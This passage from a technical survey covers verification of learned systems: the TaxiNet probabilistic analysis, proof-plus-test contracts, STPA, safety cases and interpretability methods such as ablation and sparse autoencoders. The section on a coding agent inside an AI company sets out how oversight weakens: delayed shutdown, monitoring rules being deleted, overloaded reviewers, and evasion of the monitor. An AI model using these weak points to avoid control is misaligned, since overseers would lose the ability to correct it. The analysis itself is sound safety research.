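3. They combined these frequencies with models of the controller and the aircraft, and a program called PRISM calculated the probability that the aircraft would break each safety requirement.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) defines each entry in the table as

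α(s, s_est) = Pr[p(img) = s_est], with img drawn from c(s)

Here s is the true state, c(s) is the distribution of images the camera might take in that state, and p(img) is the state the network outputs for an image. The team needs only the network's outputs, and the table's size does not depend on the network's size.

The table also accounts for how bad steering changes what the camera sees. If the aircraft drifts to one side, the calculation switches to the error rates for images taken from that side. This works only if the test images are representative of each position, and the result does not cover conditions missing from those images.

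Even a representative set of images can give a wrong estimate of risk if errors tend to occur close together. Suppose a network misreads 20% of dark images and no bright ones, and half the images are dark. Its overall error rate is 10%, so a calculation that treats the lighting at each step as independent gives a 0.1% chance of three misreadings in a row. But the lighting on a real taxiway usually stays about the same for a whole trip. The chance is 0.8% on a dark trip and zero on a bright one, so the average is 0.4%, four times the original estimate. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses this by splitting the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets and building a separate table for each.

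The team also added a guard that uses rules to predict when the network will misread an image. They derived these rules from the activity of the network's neurons. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed the check. If the check fails a set number of times, the system can hand control to the pilot. Pasareanu reports that the guard improved safety in the calculations. But the guard isn't purely external, because it relies on the network's internal activity.

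A second analysis allows the network to output anything, without assuming how often it is right. It calculates the weakest assumption, which is the most permissive condition on the network's outputs that still keeps the aircraft safe. This condition is the property p that one part must guarantee to the other in the assume-guarantee rule. Engineers often struggle to find a suitable p, but here a program derives it from the controller and the aircraft's motion.

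The condition allows many mistakes. For example, when the aircraft is in the outer band on one side and its heading is also in an outer band, the network may wrongly report that the aircraft is near the centreline or that its heading is nearly straight, but not both at once.

Nobody can prove that TaxiNet meets the condition for every possible image, so the proposal is to monitor its reports and stop the aircraft if they violate it. The monitor receives only the reports and has to detect violations from their sequence. This protects the aircraft even in circumstances that nobody tested, but an inaccurate network may make it stop too often to be useful. The task is also unusually well suited to this approach, because both safety requirements fit on one line and an aircraft on a taxiway can safely stop.

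### Combining proofs with tests

Most systems have some components that engineers can prove things about and others that they can only test. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, built a tool that combines the two. Users divide a system into components, which may be readable code or black boxes, and give each a contract. They can support a contract with a formal proof, with tests in simulation or with an assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification. Each kind of evidence yields a lower bound p on the probability that the contract holds, and a confidence c that the bound is correct. If two contracts must both hold, the tool combines them as

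p = p₁ + p₂ − 1, with confidence c₁c₂

The probabilities of failure add up, as they did for the car's two modules. But multiplying the confidences assumes that the pieces of evidence were obtained independently.

The first case study is an emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The radar's manufacturer guarantees accurate readings if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees them if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera that uses machine learning, has no guarantee. The system takes the median of the three readings. When both guarantees apply, two readings are accurate, so the median must be accurate even if the camera's reading is wrong.

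The researchers proved this formally. The proof covered 35% of the situations they considered, so they could use all their simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, they could guarantee with 99.8% confidence that the car would keep its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the system as a whole for the same time gave 91.55%, a figure the combined method exceeded within 15 minutes.

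In a second study, a drone had to fly along a wall without coming too close to it or to the ground. The combined method guaranteed success in at least 99.81% of cases, compared with 99.61% for testing alone. The researchers spent a long time writing the proofs for the braking system by hand, but Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. A separate program, Lean, checked every proof, so using an AI to write them did not weaken the result.

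These gains came from knowledge about the conventional parts. The camera remained a black box, and in the braking study the researchers didn't use a real network but simulated one by adding random noise to the true distance. They also assumed that the brakes would work as required at least 99% of the time, and the final guarantee can't be higher than that. The guarantee applies to the simulation, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and road to future work. Both figures are lower bounds, so the real systems could be safer, but neither is close to one failure in a billion hours.

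Systems built on general-purpose models make it harder to combine evidence in this way. Zheng and colleagues, a group of fourteen researchers, list four open problems:

- **Specifications.** Requirements such as "maintain a safe distance" have no precise meaning until someone works out how they apply in each context.
- **The link to the physical world.** Engineers can verify a planner that works from a list of objects on the road. If the perception model leaves a pedestrian off the list, the planner's reasoning may be flawless and the car may still hit her.
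- **Unlike kinds of evidence.** Proofs, test statistics, simulations and records from the road rest on different assumptions, and no accepted theory says how to combine them. Zheng and colleagues warn against reducing them to a single confidence score.
- **Updates.** Replacing a model should require engineers to recheck only the contracts it affects, but they need a reliable way to tell which those are.

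Formal rules for composition are more developed than these links to the real world. Gopinath used Lean to check a rule that derives a guarantee about a whole hierarchy from obligations on its members, and applied the rule to supervised teams of AI systems. Someone would still have to prove that the real software behaves like the mathematical model.

### When there is nothing short to enforce

A guard needs a rule to enforce, and it is often impossible to write one for a general-purpose assistant. A user who asks an assistant to rewrite an essay may be improving their English or disguising plagiarism, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the guard may have no way to tell which. It would need to understand the user's situation, and a program that could do that would itself be an AI system. Bloomfield and Rushby concluded in 2024 that guards based on ethics or other general rules could provide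 only weak assurance.

Agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, are easier to guard against in some respects. A bank can block any payment above a fixed limit without knowing why the agent attempted it. But the limit won't block a smaller payment that the customer didn't need. A system can also do harm while working as intended, for instance by giving good answers to someone developing a biological weapon.

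In 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby conceded that when AI provides most of a system's functions, checking it will probably take more AI. They note that conventional software can still check certain AI-generated solutions, and that a company can look for bias by running the same case several times with small changes, such as a different race on a loan application. For other checks, they call for AI checkers that are designed differently from the models they check and "demonstrably more reliable", arranged in layers so that no single failure causes an accident.

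That reply brings back part of the original problem. If the checker is also a learned model, engineers can't explain why it is reliable either, so they would have to show that it is reliable largely by testing. Testing may work if the checker has a narrower job than the model, or if the application can tolerate occasional failures. It is much less promising for the rare, catastrophic failures that led engineers to distrust testing.

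The other part of their reply proposes measures outside the model. They want regulators to assess each deployed system in its setting, and developers of general-purpose models to provide interfaces that let application builders add their own checks. They also want society to become better at withstanding the harm that these checks don't prevent. These measures would make steps 1 to 5 possible again for particular applications, but they would not provide a rule for tasks where people recognise a good result only when they see it.

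Bloomfield and Rushby worry most about harm from general-purpose systems only a little more capable than those of 2025. They give less weight to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as people across a wide range of tasks. In July 2024 they accepted that AGI might arrive soon, but in October 2025 they called its threats remote and wrote that current technology was "a long way from delivering" real intelligence. That judgement already looks doubtful at the end of 2026. As a small example, Claude Code took minutes in the drone study over proofs of the kind that had taken the researchers a long time by hand.

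Those proofs also support Bloomfield and Rushby's engineering advice, which is to use guards when a result is hard to produce but easier to check. The researchers could rely on Lean to check the proofs and did not have to trust Claude Code. Most of the work that companies give to agents has no such checker.

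## The view that safety must be judged for the whole system over its life

A guard can enforce a rule only if someone has foreseen the danger and written the rule. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that studying a system one part at a time misses many dangers, because they come from how the parts interact. In her view, safety is a property of the whole system, including the people who build, run and use it. Safety therefore needs attention from the first design until the system goes out of use.

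### Accidents without a broken part

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 during its descent. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, explain that the descent engines had to stop as soon as the lander touched the ground, so sensors on its legs signalled contact to the software. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal behaviour, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running then. The programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

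No part had failed. Leveson and Thomas think traditional hazard analysis misses such accidents because it looks for parts that break. Engineers who analyse parts separately and then combine the results, they argue, rely on four assumptions:

- Each part operates independently.
- A part behaves the same way alone as it does in the system.
- There are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions.
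- Engineers can examine the interactions two parts at a time and then combine the results.

These assumptions hold for an object's weight, which is the sum of the weights of its pieces. They were also close enough to true for safety in older electromechanical machines. Leveson and Thomas argue that software has made them false for many modern systems, because it allows more interactions than anyone can anticipate.

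Contracts don't need all four assumptions. The assume-guarantee rule lets one part depend on another, and Rushby's version lets two parts depend on each other. But a contract has to mention everything the other parts rely on, and Leveson and Thomas use an example from aviation to show how hard that is. An aircraft's flap controller sends other systems a yes-or-no signal for "flaps extended". The signal might mean that the flaps have left the up position, which happens almost as soon as they move, or that they have reached the first extended position, which can take 5 to 10 seconds. It might mean only that the pilot has moved the lever, and then it would be wrong after a hydraulic failure. If the flap team switches from one meaning to another, the interface document stays the same, and the teams that use the signal may never hear of the change.

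The example suggests that the people who write a part's contract often don't know which details matter, because that depends on systems other people are building. It doesn't prove that contracts can't work, since a fuller contract would have specified which meaning applied.

### The steps of STPA

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller may be a pilot, a program or a manager. It sends commands to some process, receives feedback and chooses its next command using a process model, which is its information about the state of that process. For an aircraft that has just landed, the analysis might run as follows:

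1. The people with a stake in the system list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or damage to the aircraft.
2. Analysts list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. "Brake failure" doesn't qualify, because naming a part this early makes it easy to overlook other causes. The analysts then turn each hazard into a constraint, for example that the aircraft must slow down at a certain rate after landing.
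3. They draw the control structure, which shows who can command what and what feedback comes back. The flight crew commands a brake control unit, and the unit commands the wheel brakes. Sensors report the wheels' speed and whether they are carrying the aircraft's weight.
4. They look for unsafe control actions. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* gives four types: a necessary command is missing, a command is unsafe, a command comes too early or too late, or it stops too soon or lasts too long. Here, the control unit might not apply the brakes after landing.
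5. They write causal scenarios that explain how this could happen. Perhaps the runway is so wet that the wheels slide, and the control unit does not register that the aircraft is down.

Leveson and Thomas describe a similar, real accident. An aircraft's software prevented pilots from using the thrust reversers in the air, where they are dangerous. When the aircraft landed on a very wet runway, its wheels hydroplaned and the software did not register the landing. The pilots could not use the reversers to slow down, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. The software was a guard in the sense of the previous section, and it helped cause the accident by blocking a command that had become safe.

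Thomas (2024) describes the Mars accident in the same terms. The unsafe control action was the command to switch off the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air. The computer issued it because vibration in the legs had produced a false touchdown signal, which made its process model place the spacecraft on the ground.

### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a hypothetical, typical AI company that uses its own model to write code. They based the company on public documents and assumed that it already monitors the agent, restricts its access and has people review the code the agent writes.

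They listed six losses, including people losing control of the company's code or infrastructure, and eight hazards, including safeguards that don't match what the model can do. Their control structure has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. The safety team can shut down a running copy of the agent, and the unsafe control action they highlight is doing so too late, after the agent has produced something harmful. In one scenario, the team sees the need to act but the approval procedure takes too long. In another, the warning is waiting in a queue.

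Testing the model would reveal neither problem. Nor would testing the shutdown command, which works.

Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. They looked for gaps in the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, and found that the frameworks name someone with the authority to expand a deployment but nobody with the authority to cut it back, though such a person may exist inside the companies. They also examined how safeguards weaken in ordinary use. Exceptions to the agent's permissions pile up, staff delete monitoring rules that never catch anything, and the same number of reviewers receive more and more code. Each change is reasonable but reduces the chance of catching a mistake. Reviewers also read the agent's explanation of its code before or alongside the code, so they tend to confirm what the agent meant to do and may not judge the code independently.

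Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of these possibilities occurs in a real company, because that would take operational data that only the companies have. They add that other analysts might draw a different control structure from the same documents, and that language models suggested many of the candidate scenarios. The analysis of gradual weakening also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitor.

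### The dispute over safety cases

Many of the decisions that shape such an agent come long before deployment. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that safety cases for advanced AI mostly ignore these decisions. In industries such as aviation, they write, a safety case starts with development and continues until the system goes out of service. The AI versions, including Clymer and colleagues' framework, concentrate on the decision to deploy. Their argument for a system's safety is that its developers have tested it and found nothing wrong.

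Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft. Engineers test aircraft, for instance by simulating bird strikes, but the main reason to trust an aircraft is that its designers made choices that reduce the chance of harm. The equivalent for AI would include filtering information about weapons out of the training data and discussing, before building a new kind of model, whether people will still be able to follow its reasoning.

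Feakins and colleagues also criticise work that does consider development, such as *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety*, published in 2025 by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. They acknowledge that the paper describes steps developers should take before deployment, connects the safety case to risk assessment, and discusses how far current training methods encourage models to deceive. But it proposes separate cases for separate stages, such as a "pretraining safety case" for the first and largest phase of training, and they object that the stages are too closely related to assess one at a time. They also reject the paper's suggestion that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems, since a powerful and opaque system seems to need a careful organisation even more.

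A company needs a separate pretraining case because it has to decide whether to begin a training run before there is a model to test. But the later case can be wrong if it takes the earlier one's conclusion for granted. Suppose the pretraining case assumes that only a small team will use the model, and the company then gives all its engineers access. The pretraining case may have been correct when the company approved it, but somebody has to check its assumptions again. Nobody did this for the software that Ariane 5 inherited from Ariane 4.

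Feakins and colleagues' example also divides the argument. Its top-level claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The example splits this claim into two dangers, deception by the model and help with making weapons, and then splits those into development, deployment and the period afterwards. Unlike Hilton and colleagues' proposal, it covers all the stages in one argument, which makes it easier to see when a claim about one stage depends on a claim about another. But it is a sketch, and Feakins and colleagues offer no evidence that a case of this kind would catch dangers that separate cases miss.

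Leveson is sceptical of safety cases in general. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that some criticisms rest on false premises, such as the idea that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a concern, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe may overlook evidence that it isn't. Habli is also one of the three critics of AI safety cases, who object largely to cases being written at the end of AI development. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) argues that a team that treats the case as paperwork is likely both to write it after the fact and to find what it hoped to find.

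### Records, monitoring and resident assessors

Supporters of the whole-life view want developers to keep a hazard log, a running record of the dangers they have found and what they are doing about each. Leveson and Thomas say teams should maintain the log throughout development, and operators should continue it as they gain experience. AI companies already publish test results and descriptions of risks when they release a model, and Feakins and colleagues think this puts them in a good position to keep such logs.

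Feakins and colleagues show what an entry might contain. Developers find that the training data includes information relevant to chemical or biological weapons, but there is too much data for them to remove all of this information. They train the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. This works imperfectly, so they also train it to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named person then accepts the remaining risk, including the risk that human feedback has made the model more inclined to flatter users. A test at release might show only that the model usually refuses.

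Evidence about process has its own weakness. Writing in another context, Leveson says in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019) that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, which rigorous development does nothing to correct. Similarly, a company could carefully document every training decision and still produce a dangerous model if it misunderstood what the training would do.

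A system also needs monitoring after release because its surroundings change. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that a system working in the open world will meet things it has never seen, such as a new kind of vehicle. Its operators then have to collect data, retrain the perception system and adjust the controls. If changing anything can change everything, as the Google engineers put it, each round of retraining also weakens earlier evidence that the system is safe.

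Leveson, in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, looks for signs that an accident is becoming more likely. A maintenance backlog is a general sign, but she wants indicators specific to each system. For coding agents, Carlucci and colleagues suggest measuring how long it takes to act on an alert, how much agent-written code each reviewer receives, and how many exceptions to the rules are in force and for how long. Because attackers could exploit some of these details, Carlucci and colleagues propose publishing summaries and giving the full data to a designated auditor.

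Outside groups already test some models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, has tested some of OpenAI's models before release. An auditor could go further and work inside an AI company, as bank examiners work inside the banks they supervise.

Assessors in this position could learn things that no test of a finished model reveals, such as whether a company acts on its own alarms. But a company that lets them in voluntarily can limit what they see and publish. If they report nothing about a subject, it may have been outside their scope.

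### What STPA leaves unsettled

STPA also divides the system into parts. Leveson and Thomas state that their idea of a system assumes it can be "separated into components". Their method is distinctive because analysts begin with losses to the whole system and keep track of the commands and feedback between parts as they add detail.

Analysts using STPA still have to put the parts back together. They assign each controller responsibilities that should together keep the system safe, but they have to judge whether those responsibilities are enough, because STPA has nothing like the assume-guarantee rule to prove it. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal way to write scenarios so that reviewers can look for gaps. Leveson concedes that no process short of mathematics can ensure that the list of scenarios is complete.

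The last step of STPA, explaining why a controller might issue a bad command, is harder when the controller is an opaque neural network, because analysts may not know what its process model contains. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI, lists opacity and uncertain capabilities among the special challenges. Analysts can still use STPA to work out what would happen if the model issued a bad command, so the method is most useful for improving the safeguards around the model.

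STPA also gives no probability of failure. Leveson replies that the usual probabilities are unreliable, because they are based on the past and tend to leave out software, human error and combinations of failures. She cites the official risk assessment for an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter, which rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable. STPA found realistic and fairly likely ways for it to happen. In another project, managers ignored the STPA results for a naval vessel before it went into service, and within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine. Leveson says the cause sounds like a scenario that STPA had identified.

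An accident is easier to recognise in a long list of scenarios once it has happened, and Leveson chose both examples to support her own method. A better test is to have analysts study a system that has had an accident they don't know about. Leveson and Thomas report that in some such comparisons only STPA found the cause.

Leveson suggests ranking controls instead of estimating probabilities. The best controls are designs that eliminate the cause of a hazard, followed by designs that make the cause rarer, then measures that detect it and limit the harm, and finally training and procedures alone. She admits that this ranking assumes stronger controls make accidents less likely, but considers it better than inventing numbers. Carlucci and colleagues similarly don't estimate the probability that people lose control of an AI system, because there are no past catastrophes to count and tests of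 how models are inclined to behave are still immature.

A ranking can help engineers choose between two designs, but it can't show whether the better one meets a numerical target such as the one for airliners. Whoever approves or refuses a deployment would still have to decide how much risk the remaining scenarios carry.

That person may also see only part of the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, imagine a company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of their software. The company can study its robots and its own engineers, but another company trained the model. AI developers do not currently supply safety cases for their models as components, but Barrett and colleagues conclude that such customers would benefit from having one to use in their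 own argument about the whole system.

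## Do trained networks have separable mechanisms?

A developer could write a much more useful safety case for its model if the model had separable mechanisms. The developer could identify the mechanism behind a risky behaviour, show that nothing else produces that behaviour, and recheck only that mechanism after an update. Experiments give partial evidence that trained networks have such mechanisms. Researchers can now find parts of a network that have recognisable functions and are inactive most of the time, but they can't reliably predict what will happen when they remove many of these parts at once.

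### Why the obvious parts are the wrong ones

A language model has some obvious parts. It splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of artificial neurons. Each head and block adds its output to a running total. At the end, the model converts the total into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

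Neurons, attention heads and layers don't reliably have one job each. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, note that researchers first hoped to use neurons and attention heads as their units, but found that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. A single job can also be spread across several heads. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, one head looked like a textbook "previous-token head" because it gave most of its attention to the token just before, but other heads in the same layer did some of the same work. The researchers traced this work to two pieces of the layer's weights that ran through several heads. When they removed one of them, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply. A whole layer is an even worse unit, since each layer in this model contains six heads and 3,072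 neurons.

One reason neurons make poor parts is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if it gives each feature a direction of its own and lets the directions overlap. Suppose a layer in a driving network has two neurons and has to represent three features. It can place them 120 degrees apart:

cyclist = (1, 0)

traffic light = (−½, √3/2)

puddle = (−½, −√3/2)

The next layer computes how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each neuron's activity by the feature's matching coordinate, adding the results and setting negative totals to zero. A cyclist alone gives 1 for "cyclist" and −½ for the other two features, which becomes 0, so the result is correct. A cyclist and a traffic light together produce the activity (½, √3/2), and both features score only ½. If all three features are present, they cancel out and each scores 0. The scheme works as long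 as the features rarely occur together.

Suppose an inspector looks for the cyclist neuron. The first neuron has a value of 1 for a cyclist, but it also has a value of −½ for a traffic light or a puddle. Switching it off erases the cyclist and weakens the other two features by a quarter. Testing single neurons would therefore suggest that the layer has two parts with mixed roles, when it has three separate parts, one for each feature.

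Superposition can greatly reduce the number of neurons a network needs. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a theoretical design in which 64 circuits share layers only 21 neurons wide, with one circuit running at a time. So superposition doesn't rule out separable mechanisms, but it hides them and leaves some interference between them. At best, a network like this is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense.

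### What happens when researchers remove a part

The natural way to test a part is ablation, which means switching it off and seeing how much worse the output gets. This measures the part's importance only if the rest of the network behaves as it did before.

When one part of a network is removed, other parts often compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, switched off single attention layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters while it completed factual sentences. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so they could calculate its direct contribution to the answer's score. They expected removing a layer to lower the score by at least that much, but the score usually fell by less. In some cases a later attention layer increased its own contribution. Some later blocks of neurons, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it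 less. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. It was incomplete, and it varied so much between prompts that they doubted it had a single explanation.

Work from 2026 gives more precise evidence, much of it from one small task. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure the margin, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, three heads are known to supply the right name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing all three changes the margin, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three together with the eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of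 their separate effects. Testing the heads one at a time would therefore underestimate the importance of both groups.

Gong and colleagues proved that no cleverer way of scoring heads one at a time can be sure to avoid this. Imagine a backup head that contributes nothing while the main heads work, and a useless head that never contributes anything. In the intact model, the two can look identical. They can have the same activity, and neither removing them nor nudging them affects the output. They differ only once the main heads have gone. So the researchers score each head u by how much its importance grows when they first remove a chosen set S:

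growth(u) = (effect of removing u after S has gone) − (effect of removing u while S is present)

This ranked the eight known backups far above most other heads, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best score calculated from the intact model was 0.67. When the team removed other trios of heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups seem to belong to this particular circuit. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that compensation in a vision model also depended on what the missing block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

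But somebody has to choose S. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore 487,344 possible trios, and it is a tiny model.

Researchers also disagree about whether the backups are dormant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that no component switches on when another is removed. In their account, some components always oppose the main signal, and their opposition disappears when the signal does, which looks like repair. Deleting a component can't distinguish the two explanations, so they varied its signal gradually.

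They did this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true. Let λ be the strength of the main signal, with 1 for its normal value, 0 for no information about true or false, and −1 for the signal that belongs to the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component r to the verdict then followed a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is what r contributes regardless of the main signal, and γ_r is a fixed number that is negative if r opposes the main signal. An emergency backup's contribution would instead stay flat until the signal fell below some level, then rise. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at two others, typically to within 9% of the component's range. The response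 levelled off past λ = −1.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, self-repair is much less of a problem for checking by parts. Simon could ignore or average the interactions in his building because he had a table of fixed coefficients for them. The γ_r are similar coefficients, and a composition rule could include them. Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict their size from the weights alone (rank correlation 0.73). This doesn't contradict Gong and colleagues' proof, because the proof covers only scores based on activity and on small or complete changes to one component, not reading the connections between components. However, Ahmad and colleagues selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so 68 out of 81 isn't an estimate for a whole network. In the Mary-and-John circuit, three of the ten heads they could test didn't follow the law.

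Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found signs of both processes. They divided the effect of removing heads into amounts that add up exactly:

harm to the margin = contribution removed − suppression released − response of other components − change in normalisation

Normalisation is a final rescaling of the running total. After the removal of ten heads from GPT-2 XL, the network compensated by 0.97 logits. Heads that normally suppress the answer accounted for 0.32 of this by suppressing it less, and other components accounted for 0.51 by contributing more.

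They then compared six models of one family, all trained on the same data in the same order, at the point in each where the removed heads had been contributing 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, compensated for the whole loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, compensated for only about a quarter, leaving a loss of 0.38 logits. If other circuits behave the same way, ablation measures a part's importance more accurately in a large model than in the small ones where researchers discovered the problem. So far the evidence concerns one circuit, and 12 billion parameters is small by current standards.

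### Features that depend on the search

If neurons are the wrong units, researchers can look for the directions instead. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity x as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary of directions:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f contains the strength of each entry, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The columns of W_dec are the directions, W_enc detects them, and b_enc and b_dec are fixed offsets. Training minimises

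‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

where the first term is the error in the reconstruction x̂, S(f) is a penalty for using many entries, and λ now sets how heavy that penalty is. Applied to the layer with two neurons, a good autoencoder would find three entries: cyclist, traffic light and puddle.

People can often recognise what a dictionary entry stands for, and some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. According to Leask and colleagues, the set of features would then have to be unique and complete, and each feature would have to be atomic, meaning that it doesn't split into simpler ones.

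Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by moving entries into it from a larger one. The test used autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 entries. If the reconstruction improves, the new entry holds information that the small dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the small dictionary already covered that information, and the stitched version now counts it twice. The larger dictionaries contained both kinds of entry. Each of the four steps examined, from 768 entries up to 12,288, added new information, so the smaller dictionaries had been incomplete.

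"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are atomic by training a second autoencoder on them. This meta-autoencoder broke down many of the entries. For example, it split an entry for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

For example, suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary can list these six features or all nine combinations. Describing a blue square takes two entries from the six-entry dictionary but only one from the nine-entry dictionary, so the penalty favours the longer dictionary, even though the network is the same.

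In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified case with two features that the usual penalties favor merging them into a single entry. Suppose two features at right angles have strengths 3 and 4. If the penalty is the sum of the strengths, it is 7 for two separate entries but √(3² + 4²) = 5 for a combined entry that reconstructs the same activity. The same penalties can also leave gaps in general features. An entry for "starts with S" may not activate on "short" because a more specific entry already covers that word. An inspector who relied on the general entry would miss those cases without knowing it.

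Jin and colleagues reduced both problems with a penalty that compares many samples at once, and their reconstructions were no worse. Their result also confirms that the list of features depends partly on the penalty. Leask and colleagues aren't sure that a network has one correct list, and they advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. A dictionary chosen this way can still be useful, but it can't support a claim to have examined every feature in the model, because the number of features depends on the researcher's choices.

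### Splitting the weights

Autoencoders describe a network's activity, which is the result of its computation. Bushnaq and colleagues instead split up the weights that do the computing, using a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition. Its direct predecessor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), worked on toy models.

A weight matrix W is a table of numbers that turns one list of activity into another. The method writes each matrix as a sum:

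W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each product U_c V_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix. It adds the direction U_c to the output in proportion to how much of the direction V_c the incoming activity contains. The remainder Δ is the part of the original matrix that these products leave out. There can be more products than the original matrix has rows or columns, so the method can in principle find mechanisms in superposition.

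A second network, the causal-importance function, is then used to work out which pieces the model needs at each token. It takes in the model's activity and gives each piece a number g_c between 0 and 1. If g_c is 0, removing all or part of the piece should not affect the output. If g_c is 1, the piece has to stay. Based on its published dimensions, this second network has more than 400 million parameters, compared with 28 million in the weights it helps to explain. It is therefore at least as opaque as the model, but the researchers don't have to trust it, because they can remove the pieces scored as unimportant and check whether the output changes.

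In these tests they run the model with each piece at strength

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c, where r_c is between 0 and 1

An important piece stays at full strength whatever r_c is, while an unimportant one can take any strength. Training then adjusts the pieces and the importance function together to minimise a weighted sum of five losses:

L = β₁L_adv + β₂L_rand + β₃L_imp + β₄L_freq + β₅L_Δ

1. L_adv is the change in the model's output when an opponent chooses the r_c to do as much damage as possible.
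2. L_rand is the change when the r_c are random.
3. L_imp grows with the number of important pieces at each token, so training keeps the lists short.
4. L_freq charges extra for pieces that are important often. A piece that is fully important at 8 positions costs 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25. Two pieces that are important at 4 positions each cost 8 × log₂ 5 between them, or about 19. This encourages training to separate two unrelated jobs that have ended up in one piece, which the researchers had seen happen.
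5. L_Δ is the size of the remainder.

The first two losses require that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination. A weaker test, which only removes them all at once, would miss pairs that cancel each other out. Suppose that on one input, piece A raises a logit by 5 and piece B lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so the weaker test would call both unimportant. Now suppose another input needs A but not B. An explanation that combines the two cases would keep A and drop B, making the logit 5 too high on the first input. Under the stricter requirement, both pieces count as important on the first input, so the combined explanation keeps both and avoids this error.

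It also discourages the kind of splitting that affects autoencoders. A decomposition could cut one mechanism into a hundred narrow versions, each for a slightly different input, and treat only one as important at a time. But with the other 99 set to random strengths, the output would be far too large. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number, the number in regular use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. With two methods that split activity rather than weights, the number in regular use grew roughly in line with the number available. This seems to remove at least one source of arbitrariness, though a quite different way of splitting the weights might still find other pieces.

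### What the numbers say about separability

The researchers decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. That total includes the parameters that convert tokens to and from activations, which they did not decompose. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were live, meaning that their average importance was above one millionth. The model needed about 205 of the live pieces, or 2.1%, at each token.

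That fits the assumption that a network uses only some of its mechanisms at a time. But training rewarded short lists, so the figure means little unless the model still works with most of the other pieces reduced or removed. The table gives the model's prediction error under different treatments. The last column converts that error into training time, so 10% means that the altered model predicts text about as well as the original did after a tenth of its training.

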